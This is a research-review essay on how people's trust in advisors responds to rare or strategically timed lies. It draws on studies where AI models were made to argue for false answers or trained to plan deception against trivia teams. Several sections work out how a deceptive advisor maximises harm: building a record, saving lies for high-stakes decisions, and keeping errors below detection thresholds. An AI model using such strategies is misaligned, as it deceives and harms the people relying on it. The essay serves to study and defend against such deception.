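Research on automation describes a related problem called complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little to catch its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine failed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a low or a high level, or changed every ten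 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people noticed substantially fewer failures when reliability was constant.

The constant conditions included a routine with low reliability, so the comparison shows the effect of constant reliability more directly than the effect of accuracy. This differs slightly from the idea that people stop watching a machine because it is nearly always right. An advisor that lies on one decision in twenty every month would still have constant reliability.

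Complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people noticed failures very efficiently however reliable the automated routine was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, also found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In experiments on AI advice, participants usually have nothing to do except judge the advice. An office worker who asks a chatbot a question while finishing a report is more like the participants in the flight simulator, and she may check less carefully than the advice experiments suggest.

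The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the broader term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some people over-rely on AI, but it is much harder to predict how much people will over-rely on a particular chatbot.

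### Rare lies carry little weight in people's experience

Even a person who notices the occasional lie has to estimate how often the advisor lies. People who learn odds from experience tend to underweight rare events, meaning they choose as if those events were rarer than they are. Much of the evidence comes from gambles that people try repeatedly without reading the odds. When people do read the odds, they often make the opposite mistake and give a small chance too much weight.

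Small samples are part of the reason. The 60% of people who meet no lie in their first ten decisions would underestimate the risk even if they could recognise every lie. Relying on recent experience adds to the problem, because a person's last five decisions have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of containing no lie, however many she noticed before.

This view can be reconciled with Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, because a person can react strongly to a lie and still give rare lies too little weight overall. She may ignore the advisor for a few decisions after catching it, then return to her old level of reliance as good answers replace the lie in her recent experience. At any moment, most users would be in a stretch of honest answers.

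Gambles give people more feedback than advice does, because players see what they won or lost. Someone who receives a convincing lie may never see its result, so she sees even fewer bad outcomes than the advisor's true record contains. However, people can judge an advisor dishonest, which they can't do with a gamble, and someone who makes that judgment may treat one lie as evidence about all the advisor's other answers.

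### Fan and colleagues' test with 40 explanations

These mechanisms come mostly from research on other tasks, but Fan and colleagues tested AI explanations directly. In their study, 205 people rated their trust in 40 AI answers, 30 of which were wrong, and average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 on a 7-point scale.

The questions came from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. For each assigned answer, right or wrong, Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote a short explanation meant to persuade the reader that the answer was correct. Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. They then used smaller models to rate how trustworthy the explanations seemed and discarded the lowest-rated ones after checking them by hand, so participants saw the more convincing ones.

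One sample question is what keeps food out of the larynx when a person swallows. The AI's answer is that the epiglottis moves upward, but it actually folds down over the airway. The explanation cites a real medical textbook and compares the epiglottis to a lid that covers the airway, which is broadly right. A reader can find nearly all of it plausible without noticing that a lid moving upward would open the airway.

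Participants gave a reason for each rating. They cited the explanation on about 65% of questions, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones, but they did so for only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

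The near-tie between 4.53 and 4.59 makes people look worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were. Participants gave their reasons after seeing the answer, so someone who recognised a mistake could say she had relied on her own knowledge, which removed her rating from the comparison. Across all questions, people rated right answers 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart somewhat, but not well enough to give them much protection.

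They did much better in some subjects than in others:

| Subject | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

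In medicine and business, people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in these fields can sound factual and authoritative even when the answer is wrong. These two reversals are less certain than they look, because the tests treat every rating as independent although each participant gave up to 40. The gaps of more than a point in the last three rows are more convincing.

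Difficulty had a similar effect. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, trust was 0.20 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This supports the view that plausible deception keeps reliance high, because people have most reason to ask for advice on questions they find hard.

The most persuasive explanations generally had a neutral tone and supported the answer with citations, statistics or, in mathematics, a proof. Flattery and emotional language were less persuasive. A deceptive explanation that reads like ordinary expert advice gives the reader little reason to doubt it.

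### Whether trust held up over the series

The drop from 4.9 to 4.5 comes from Fan and colleagues' plot of average trust. Their statistical model gives a smaller decline of 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 over the whole series. The difference suggests that some of the drop came in the first few questions. Both declines are small compared with the variation between people, whose typical trust levels had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points in the same model.

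Those differences also make the low trust after ten "detected" deceptions in a row weak evidence about learning. The opposite finding has the same flaw. Fan and colleagues report that trust rose above 5.8 after ten "non-attack" cases in a row, but they defined non-detection as a rating of 5 or more, which trusting people give anyway.

Participants' general trust in AI also changed little between the start and end of the survey. About 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% moved the other way.

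The study is good evidence that plausible explanations can limit the loss of trust, but it did not test rare deception. Three quarters of the advice was false, so participants had many more chances to notice a lie than they would with a mostly honest advisor. Trust still barely changed, which somewhat strengthens the view that rare deception would keep reliance high. But the advisor never built up the accurate record that is supposed to make people complacent, and its lies were too common to produce a prevalence effect.

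Participants were also not told the correct answers, so they had no sure way of knowing when an answer was wrong. It is unsurprising, then, that a wrong answer hardly affected their trust in the next one. The result fits the claim that undetected errors do not reduce trust, but it cannot show how participants would have reacted if they had found out.

It also does not show that reliance stayed high, because it measured only trust. An average of 4.5 is only half a point above the middle of the scale, and someone with that level of trust might follow the advice, ignore it or look for a second opinion.

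Two other features of the experiment differ from everyday use and probably have opposite effects on reliance. Participants had to rate their trust after every answer, which would be a trigger for doubt under truth-default theory. But they had little chance to act on that doubt by looking something up, because the survey warned anyone who left the page and the researchers excluded nine people who left it more than five times.

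## Advisors that choose when to lie

If an advisor's lies occur at random, its past accuracy is a fair guide to whether its next answer is true. An advisor that plans ahead, or whose operator plans for it, can tell the truth when a lie would gain little and lie when it would do the most damage. The same number of lies can then do a person far more harm, and a good track record becomes weaker evidence that the next answer is true.

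### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple model of how trust follows a track record. Trust is a number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta distribution, which is a family of probability curves over that range. If a person starts with no leaning either way, the distribution is

$$\text{Beta}(1 + w_s n_s,\; 1 + w_f n_f)$$

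Here $n_s$ is the number of times the advice seemed right, $n_f$ is the number of failures the person noticed, and $w_s$ and $w_f$ are the weights she gives to each success and failure. The average of the distribution is her predicted trust:

$$\text{mean trust} = \frac{1 + w_s n_s}{2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f}$$

Guo and Yang assumed that people see every result immediately, so their counts reflect real successes and failures. With a deceptive advisor, a person can count only what she notices, so a lie she believes is added to $n_s$ as a success.

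They tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones while searching their images for threats, with help from an imperfect automatic detector, and rated their trust after every trial. The model's predictions were off by about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. Its predictions were helped by using each person's ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that.

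For most participants $w_f$ was larger than $w_s$, so a failure counted for more than a success. The model fitted some people poorly. Guo and Yang call those whose trust swung widely "oscillators" and those who reported very little trust throughout "disbelievers".

### How harsh punishment can make up for unseen lies

In an illustrative example, an advisor gives advice on 50 decisions and lies on five, so its true accuracy is 0.90. A person gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 2. If she notices only one lie, she counts 49 successes and one failure, and her mean trust is 50/53, or 0.94, which is slightly too high. If she notices all five, her mean trust is 46/57, or 0.81, which is too low.

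| Lies noticed | Mean trust if a failure has weight 2 | Mean trust if a failure has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One of five | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| All five | 0.81 | 0.64 |

If a person notices one lie in five and gives each lie she notices a weight of 5, she ends up with a trust of 0.89, almost exactly the advisor's accuracy. The extra weight makes up for the four lies she misses for each one she notices. An apparent overreaction to a single error can therefore be about right when most errors stay hidden.

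The weight that produces this match depends on the detection rate. With *p* again as the share of decisions with a lie and *d* as the detection rate, trust settles at the advisor's true accuracy over a long series when

$$\frac{w_f}{w_s} = \frac{1 - pd}{(1 - p)\,d}$$

If an advisor lies on one decision in ten, each failure people notice should count the same as a success if they notice every lie. It should count about twice as much if they notice half, 5.4 times as much if they notice one in five, and 22 times as much if they notice one in twenty. But people can't work out their own detection rate from experience, because they count the lies they miss as successes. They would need an outside check on a sample of the answers.

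The comparison also treats a trust of 0.90 as a belief that the advisor is right 90% of the time, but people do not necessarily use rating scales that way. In addition, a weight of 5 lowers trust much too far when an advisor is honest and its mistakes are easy to see. If such an advisor made five visible mistakes in 50 decisions, her trust would fall to 0.64.

### Why this fails when the advisor saves its lies

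Suppose that 45 of the 50 decisions are worth one point each and the other five are worth 20 points each, for a total of 145. On her own, the person would get 70% of the decisions right and earn about 102 points on average. If she always follows an advisor that lies on five decisions at random, she earns about 131 on average, but if the advisor lies on the five 20-point decisions instead, she earns 45.

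Both advisors are right on 90% of decisions. If the person notices one lie in five, she trusts both equally, because the model weights all decisions equally, whatever they are worth. Her trust of 0.89 is close to the actual accuracy of the advisor that saves its lies for important decisions, yet she would have earned more than twice as much by ignoring it. Important decisions are worth 20 points here, but she does better alone once each is worth about four times an ordinary one.

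The harsh weight also acts too late. If the important decisions come last, she has seen 45 true answers when the first lie arrives, and her trust is 0.98 whatever weight she gives to failures. A long record then softens the blow when she does notice a lie. With a weight of 2, one noticed failure after five successes lowers her trust from 0.86 to 0.67, while one after 45 successes lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.94. (The order of errors can matter in a similar way when an advisor does not plan them.)

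Keeping a separate count for important decisions would help. She would start that count at 0.5, and with a weight of 5 a single noticed lie would lower it to 0.14. But she would give an honest advisor no credit for its record on ordinary decisions. She would also still have to notice the lie and know beforehand which decisions were important.

### Building a reputation and cashing in on it

Economists began studying why advisors lie selectively long before AI advisors existed. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) borrow an example from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. When a large party came to dinner, a waiter would tell the first guest that the starter they had picked was not at its best and suggest a cheaper one. Having won the table's trust, he recommended the most expensive wine.

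*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust an advisor whose motives are uncertain. The advisor can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, it later benefits from exploiting that reputation. According to Morris's summary of the result in *Political Correctness* (2001), an advisor whose interests are opposed to the decision-maker's therefore sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

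An example with two decisions shows how such an advisor chooses when to lie. A person thinks there is an 80% chance that her advisor is honest and a 20% chance that it is hostile and wants her to be as wrong as possible. Each decision has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and only the advisor knows which is right. She places a slider anywhere between them. Her loss is the square of her distance from the right answer (on a scale from 0 to 1), multiplied by the importance of the decision. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the advice is true, her best choice is to place the slider 80% of the way from the other answer to the advised one. She learns the right answer after each decision.

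Suppose the final decision is five times as important as the opening one. The way to solve such a game is to start at the end:

1. On the final decision, a hostile advisor has no reputation left to protect, so it lies. If it has not given itself away, the person trusts it at 80%, and the lie costs her 0.8² × 5 = 3.2.
2. If it lied on the opening decision, she now knows that it is hostile. She ignores it and leaves the slider in the middle, which costs her 0.5² × 5 = 1.25.
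3. On the opening decision, a lie therefore gains a hostile advisor at most 1 straight away and 1.25 later, or 2.25 in total. The truth gains it nothing straight away but 3.2 later, so it tells the truth.

The person can work this out too, so she can trust the opening answer completely. But she learns nothing about the advisor when the answer proves true, because a hostile advisor would have given the same one. Her trust at the final decision is still 80%. In the Beta model, the true answer would have raised her trust, however little was at stake.

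The outcome depends on how much more important the final decision is:

| Importance of the final decision, relative to the opening one | How often a hostile advisor lies on the opening decision | Trust in the final answer after a true opening answer |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Always | 100% |
| Equal | 83% | 96% |
| Twice | 23% | 84% |
| Three times or more | Never | 80% |

In the middle rows, the hostile advisor has to choose unpredictably between lying on the opening decision and waiting to lie later. If it always lied on the opening decision, a true answer there would prove that an advisor was honest, so the hostile advisor would gain more by waiting. If it always waited, the person would trust the opening answer completely, so the hostile advisor would gain more by lying immediately.

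People often test a new advisor on small matters before asking about a large one. In this example, the test works well if the two decisions are about equally important but reveals nothing if the final one matters three times as much. Raising the stakes gradually should therefore reveal more than asking many trivial questions and then a crucial one, although it means accepting some losses along the way.

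An advisor's concern for its reputation also does some good. Morris describes a discipline effect, in which a bad advisor gives less biased advice to keep its reputation, and a sorting effect, in which the decision-maker learns something about which kind of advisor she has. Sobel uses the theory to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. A person may get years of accurate advice from an advisor that is waiting for a chance to deceive her, and whether she ends up better off depends on how much is at stake when it does.

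### Whether people see the lie coming

Ettinger and Jehiel tested a game of this kind with students in Paris. In each of 20 periods, a sender told a receiver whether a hidden number was 0 or 1. The receiver chose a position between the two and then learned the truth. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. In the main version, a fifth of the senders were machines that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's position was from the hidden number. The receivers knew the share of machines and knew that human senders lied about half the time over the 20 periods, but the experimenters did not tell them what those senders wanted.

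About a quarter of the time, across several variants of the game, human senders told the truth for four periods and then lied in the fifth. This earned them more than the other tactics they used. Most receivers who had seen no lie were no more cautious in the fifth period. If everyone had reasoned as game theory assumes, senders in the main version would have used the tactic only about 14% of the time, and it would have earned them no more than the alternatives.

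Ettinger and Jehiel's explanation is that about three quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely. A coarse receiver knows that human senders lie half the time and assumes they do so at random. After four true messages, such a receiver would raise the estimated chance of facing a machine from 20% to 80% and put the chance that the fifth message is a lie at only 10%. These estimates would be correct if the lies were random, but the human senders who had told four truths and were about to lie slightly outnumbered the machines.

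In another variant, the experimenters told receivers what the human senders were paid for. The tactic still gave senders an advantage the first two times people played the game, but from the third time on the advantage was no longer significant. People can thus learn to expect a well-timed lie if they know the advisor's motive, see every lie afterwards and face the same tactic several times. A chatbot user may lack all three conditions. On the other hand, the messages in this game were only numbers, so receivers had no explanation to check for flaws and could rely only on the sender's track record.

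### How honest mistakes give lies cover

In the two-decision example, a single lie exposes a hostile advisor because an honest one never makes a mistake. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisors with imperfect information, such as company insiders and financial gurus. When a forecast turns out to be false, the public cannot be sure whether it was a lie or an honest mistake. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

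An advisor's mistakes can make its lies hard to detect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an honest advisor is wrong on 10% of decisions, while a dishonest one also lies, so it gives false answers on 20%. A person sees every result and initially thinks her advisor is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. After one false answer, the chance that it is dishonest rises only to 67%, and six true answers in a row bring it back to about 50%. If the advisor is dishonest, she needs about 70 decisions, on average, to become 95% sure of it.

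An advisor can keep this person's trust much longer by limiting how often it gives false answers. If no more than one answer in seven is false, mistakes included, the person's suspicion will not grow on average, and the advisor can still tell about four lies in every hundred decisions. A more careful person who considers that her advisor might lie this rarely would still need more than 300 decisions, on average, to be 95% sure that one answer in seven was false rather than one in ten. This assumes that people always find out whether an answer was true, so detection would take even longer if some lies went unnoticed.

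Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) conclude in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t* that people have trouble telling an honest error from manipulation, as Jones and colleagues' participants did. They studied this in a game about a hidden pot that was either blue or red. In each of ten periods, an advisor drew balls from the pot and gave a hint about its colour, and a guesser then guessed. Some advisors were biased because they earned money whenever the guesser chose one particular colour, whatever the truth. When guessers knew that the advisor was unbiased, they followed correct hints much more often than wrong ones. When the advisor might be biased, this gap narrowed, because guessers followed fewer of the correct hints but still followed many of the wrong ones.

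Guessers who could draw their own ball in each period followed wrong hints less often. Kamijo and colleagues call this private information a "sanity check". Unlike a track record, it can expose a false answer before the person acts on it. An advisor's earlier honesty weakens the check only if it leads the person to stop looking.

The same experiment suggests that people may be less suspicious of machines. People followed hints from a computer program more often than hints from a human, and the difference was larger when the advisor was biased. They were wary of possibly biased human advisors who kept repeating the same hint, as a biased advisor would. They were less wary of programs that did this, even though the programs could also be biased. Kamijo and colleagues think this greater willingness to follow programs could help restore trust in expert advice. But when a program deceives, people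 who are less wary of repeated hints are more likely to miss a useful warning sign.

### What punishment does to the advisor

Punishing an advisor for the failures people see may only change which lies it tells. In *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020), people played a repeated game in which the uninformed player could detect some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. When players had reputations to protect, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones and did not become fundamentally more honest.

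This weakens the case for giving failures a weight of 5. The calculation held the detection rate fixed at one lie in five, but an advisor that faces a harsh penalty has more reason to choose lies that nobody will notice. Fewer of its lies are then detected, and the weight that would match trust to accuracy rises again. However, the players were humans with money at stake, and an AI advisor would behave this way only if its instructions or training led it to protect its reputation.

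Morris shows that suspicion can also distort the advice of an honest advisor. Suppose an honest financial advisor thinks a risky asset is a good buy, but her client suspects that some advisors recommend it to unload surplus stock. Recommending it will lower her reputation even if the asset does well, because dishonest advisors recommend it more often than honest ones do. She may therefore advise against it so that the client keeps listening to her on later decisions. In Morris's model, if an honest advisor cares enough about her future influence, her advice carries no information.

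### An AI trained to mislead teams

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested a planning AI advisor on 75 university students in 25 teams of three. Each team played 25 rounds of trivia with the AI. In each round, the team picked a difficulty level, and each member answered the question alone. The members then saw the AI's answer, discussed the question, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the AI. The team scored the points it had given to whoever answered correctly. Everyone saw the correct answer at the end of the round.

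For the first ten rounds, the AI gave correct answers 75% of the time and did not try to do harm. For the remaining 15, it chose between true and false answers, aiming to damage the team. The researchers had trained it to predict how much influence the team would give each player, based on past performance, and to plan its answers accordingly. Too many obvious lies would have reduced the influence it needed, so it had to balance the damage from each lie against the loss of trust.

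They built two versions of the advisor. One predicted the team's trust with a Beta model adapted from Guo and Yang, and was tested with 12 teams. The other used a neural network trained on data from the experiment, and was tested with 13. The neural network version significantly lowered the average score per round compared with the first ten rounds (p < 0.01). Scores also fell with the Beta version, but the drop could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The difference between the two versions was significant (p < 0.05), which suggests that an advisor does more harm when it predicts people's trust more accurately.

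The result also counts against the Beta model as a description of these teams, because the model predicted how they would divide their points less accurately than an assumption of equal shares. The neural network was the most accurate model, and it summarised the past by average performance over the latest five rounds. If people rely mainly on recent experience, an advisor can recover from a noticed lie sooner than the Beta model implies. But the Beta model was designed for one person and one robot, and team members also have to judge each other.

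The teams gave fewer points to the AI's answers as the rounds went by, and the decline was especially clear with the more harmful version. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people eventually learn to distrust an unreliable AI, but only after it has done significant harm. This only partly supports the view that experience protects people, because the teams' trust fell too late to prevent the losses in this game, even though they saw the correct answer after every round.

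The researchers also replayed the games with several language models dividing the points in place of the human teams. The models saw each player's record, the answers and the team's chat messages, but all of them scored significantly lower in the rounds where the AI advisor was trying to do harm. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, did slightly better than the human teams over the whole game, but its score was among those that fell the most in the harmful rounds, partly because it had started higher.

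The experiment shows that a planning advisor can harm a team, but it does not isolate the effect of planning. It mainly compares the first ten rounds with the last 15, and scores would also have fallen if the advisor had become less accurate without planning its lies. Separating the two effects would require another group of teams whose advisor told the same number of lies at random. The advantage of one planning version over the other is better evidence that strategy matters, but it comes from only 25 teams. No round was set in advance to matter more than the others, so the experiment also did not test the most damaging plan, which is to save the lies for a crucial decision.

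Trivia also gave the AI an up-to-date record of who had been right, which it used to plan. Musaffar and colleagues think that needing this record makes their method largely ineffective in the real world, where results are often delayed or ambiguous. But people would also lack clear, timely results, and the researchers warn that the harm may be greater where feedback is not immediate.

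## Whether people find out that the advice was false

On both views, people rely less on an advisor once they know it has given them false answers. The views differ on how often people find out. The teams in Musaffar and colleagues' study saw the correct answer after every round, which few chatbot users do. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test how much this feedback matters.

### The same conversations with and without feedback

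In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students answered the 30 questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers then chose five questions for each student to discuss with the AI. The first four were questions the student had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The AI argued for the correct answer on all four, two or none of these questions, depending on the group. In every group, it agreed with the student's original answer twice and disagreed twice.

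Each student felt unsure about the last question, and the AI always argued against her answer. It argued for a true position with about half the students and a false one with the rest. After each conversation, the student answered again and then saw the correct answer. Experiment 2 repeated this procedure with 128 other students but never showed them the correct answers.

Those two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in ways that affected the results. In Experiment 3, 420 students were therefore randomly assigned to receive feedback or no feedback. The AI's task was also harder, because the last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI always had to argue for a false answer. Half of these students had no conversations with the AI and saw only a one-line hint naming its answer.

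The table gives the share of people who ended up with the AI's answer to the last question:

| Experiment | Feedback | AI always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure and correct, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: sure and correct, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
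| 3: sure and correct, hint only | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: sure and correct, hint only | No | 19% | – | 16% |

With feedback, a bad record cost the AI much of its influence. The change was already visible during the opening four conversations of Experiment 1. When the AI disagreed with a student, its success rate fell from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong, and rose from 80% to 95% if it was always right. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference. An AI that had argued for four false answers in a row was as persuasive as one that had told the truth four times. (The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance.)

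Feedback did not fully protect students from false advice. On the last question of Experiment 1, their average confidence in their answer was 21% on a scale from 0 (no idea) to 100 (certain), which corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. A student with that confidence should switch only if she thinks the advisor is right more than 60% of the time. Yet 61% of students switched after seeing the advisor get four out of four questions wrong. Some would have switched without any persuasion, but the rate was still well above the 40% baseline. Feedback on a bad record brought the AI's success down to a level that chance might explain only in Experiment 3, where students were already sure of the right answer.

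A good record made both bare hints and conversations more successful, and the two effects were not significantly different on the main measure. Jones and colleagues therefore suggest that people learn from feedback whether the AI's answer is a useful cue, much as they might learn whether a fuel gauge works. They found no firm evidence that conversation builds a special kind of trust. Conversation did make the AI more persuasive overall, with a success rate of 42% compared with 17% for hints.

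### A confirmed good record makes a lie more effective

Feedback lowered reliance on the AI that was always wrong, but it seems to have raised reliance on the AI that was always right. In Experiment 3, 67% of students who had seen the latter proved right four times then gave up a correct answer they were almost certain of, compared with 38% of students who had the same conversations without feedback. Jones and colleagues don't report a separate test of this difference, but with about 50 students in each group, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

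Students also learned from the feedback that they had been wrong on two questions they felt very sure about, which may have made them doubt their next confident answer. But students whose AI was always wrong learned the same thing about themselves, and only 21% of them switched. The difference was that when the student and the AI disagreed, the student had been wrong both times with the reliable AI and right both times with the unreliable one.

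In Experiment 1, the AI gave 24 students four right answers and then argued for a false one, which 96% of them accepted. These cases resemble the plan in which an advisor builds a reputation and then exploits it, although here the researchers, not the AI, chose the timing. Prompt feedback therefore protects people from an advisor that has already misled them, but it may make them more vulnerable to an advisor that has not yet lied than they would be with no feedback.

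### Whether trust is earned or only lost

Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in the AI starts high and is lost rather than gained, although they had expected people to be wary at first and to defer to the AI once it had proved accurate. Without feedback, students in Experiment 2 followed the AI about as often as students in Experiment 1 who had seen it get everything right. The AI's success rate in persuading them also did not change from one conversation to the next. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, where everyone received feedback, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase.

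This fits Logg and colleagues' finding that people often favour an algorithm before they have seen it perform. It also changes the argument that rare deception keeps reliance high, which holds that a long run of good answers makes people less wary. If people are already unwary in the first conversation, an advisor can deceive them without first building a good record.

This conclusion is probably a little too strong. A success rate of 83% could not rise much further. The comparison also favoured the first conversation, because 80% of the AI's claims were true in that one and only about half were true in the last. When Jones and colleagues compared groups in which the AI was equally likely to be telling the truth, a perfect record raised its success from 74% to 90%. This increase was only just statistically significant, and another version of the analysis gave a weaker result. The gap between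 67% and 38% in Experiment 3 also suggests that people who are sure of their own answer trust an advisor more when they have seen its record confirmed.

### Human and AI advisors with the same record

Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues is the fairest available test of whether people punish an AI's errors more harshly than a human's. Adults recruited online made decisions after talking to either another participant, who played the advisor, or OpenAI's GPT-5. Both the human advisors and the AI argued for assigned answers. The decision-makers heard only that they would talk to "an advisor", but 94% of those who had the AI recognised that it was an AI.

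In the last conversation, the AI persuaded people 90% of the time if its four earlier answers had all been correct, and 55% of the time if only two had been. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. Errors therefore reduced the AI's persuasiveness much more, as Dietvorst and colleagues would have predicted. But the AI also started out much more persuasive, winning over 83% of people in the opening disagreements, compared with 50% for the humans. After being wrong half the time, it was still about as persuasive as a human who had been right every time.

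The human advisors were not experts, which probably explains why participants gave them so little credit for a good record. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One wrote that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Participants who learned that such an advisor was right may have put it down to luck. They thought that human and AI advisors with perfect records had been wrong about equally often, but a good record raised reliability ratings only for the AI. A doctor or an accountant who could explain a correct answer might gain more trust from being right.

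### What people notice without being told

People can sometimes recognise a false claim without feedback. To see when, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record gave no clue to whether it was telling the truth. The AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. How much the truth helped depended on how sure people were:

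| Participant's confidence in her own answer | AI argues for the truth | AI argues for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

The researchers' statistical model predicts these success rates. The AI talked people who were moderately sure out of a right answer as easily as out of a wrong one. People who were very sure resisted lies better, but the AI still talked most of them out of the right answer. Participants were that sure (90% or more) of only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

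Conversation also seems to affect whether people detect false advice. When people got only hints, without arguments, they were no better at resisting false answers than true ones, even when they felt sure. An argument gives everyone a reason to agree, but it also gives a knowledgeable person something to find fault with.

Resisting a lie did not lead people to distrust the advisor. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, students sided with the AI that always lied in 53% of disagreements, and with the one that always told the truth in 83%. Many students had evidently rejected some of the lies, yet on the last question they followed the lying AI just as often. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not confident enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. The earlier estimates of how long lies go unnoticed rest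 on the assumption that a person who spots a lie also counts it against the advisor. If she merely disagrees and moves on, her experience protects her much less than her detection rate suggests.

Students did express some doubt in their final ratings. Asked how often the AI had said incorrect things, students without feedback gave the truthful AI 3.0 on a 7-point scale and the AI that always lied 4.0. They also gave 4.0 to the AI that lied half the time, so they could not tell it from the one that always lied. Students with feedback rated the reliability of the AI that always lied at only 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still accepted its last answer, so their trust fell more than their reliance.

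Feedback did not help students tell mistakes from deliberate deception, however often the AI had been right. Even when it had been right half the time, they rated the two explanations about equally likely (4.9 out of 7 for each). A person who suspects mistakes might ask the question again, but that won't help if the system has instructions to deceive her.

The advisor occasionally abandoned its false position, but people probably cannot rely on this to warn them. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together did so in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a falsehood, and abandoned a true position in only one of 1,467. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it gave up 54% of the time, presumably because anyone can check the claim by counting backwards. But GPT-5,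 the newer model, never gave up in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the sourdough question by then, but GPT-4.5 had still given up in 4.6% of its false arguments on the remaining questions.

In Jones and colleagues' transcripts, the odds that the AI's lie would succeed were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered the participant in its opening message. In Fan and colleagues' written explanations, however, flattery was less persuasive than a neutral tone. Neither result is secure. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, and the AI may have flattered people who already seemed receptive. Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who considered themselves experienced in physics, logic or probability were not.

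### How far five conversations can take the argument

These experiments show clearly that people adjust to an advisor's record when they see the correct answers. They provide less evidence about an advisor that rarely lies, because in each group the AI was right on all, half or none of the opening questions. If it had lied at random on one question in twenty, fewer than a quarter of participants would have met a lie in five conversations, and the experiment could hardly have measured their reaction. The closest case is a lie after four true answers, but no more questions followed it, so the results do not show how discovering a single lie affects later reliance.

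The participants were also mostly students at one American university, with an average age of about 21, and nobody in the first three experiments earned anything for a right answer. People with something at stake might check more. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. Half of them received a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback on whether their answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others, but still followed more than half of it. The experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback because the same people received both.

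Five conversations may also be too few for people to learn anything without feedback. Results were more hopeful in a psychology experiment that gave participants hundreds of chances to learn.

### Learning from agreement

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots after seeing them for about a sixth of a second. They adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each judgement, one of four computer-generated advisors, each with a face and a voice, agreed or disagreed, and participants could then revise their answer and their confidence. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and each gave advice 100 times. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback.

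Participants who received no feedback still changed their confidence more in response to the more accurate advisors. They also rated these advisors as more competent, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The effect of accuracy did not differ reliably between participants with and without feedback.

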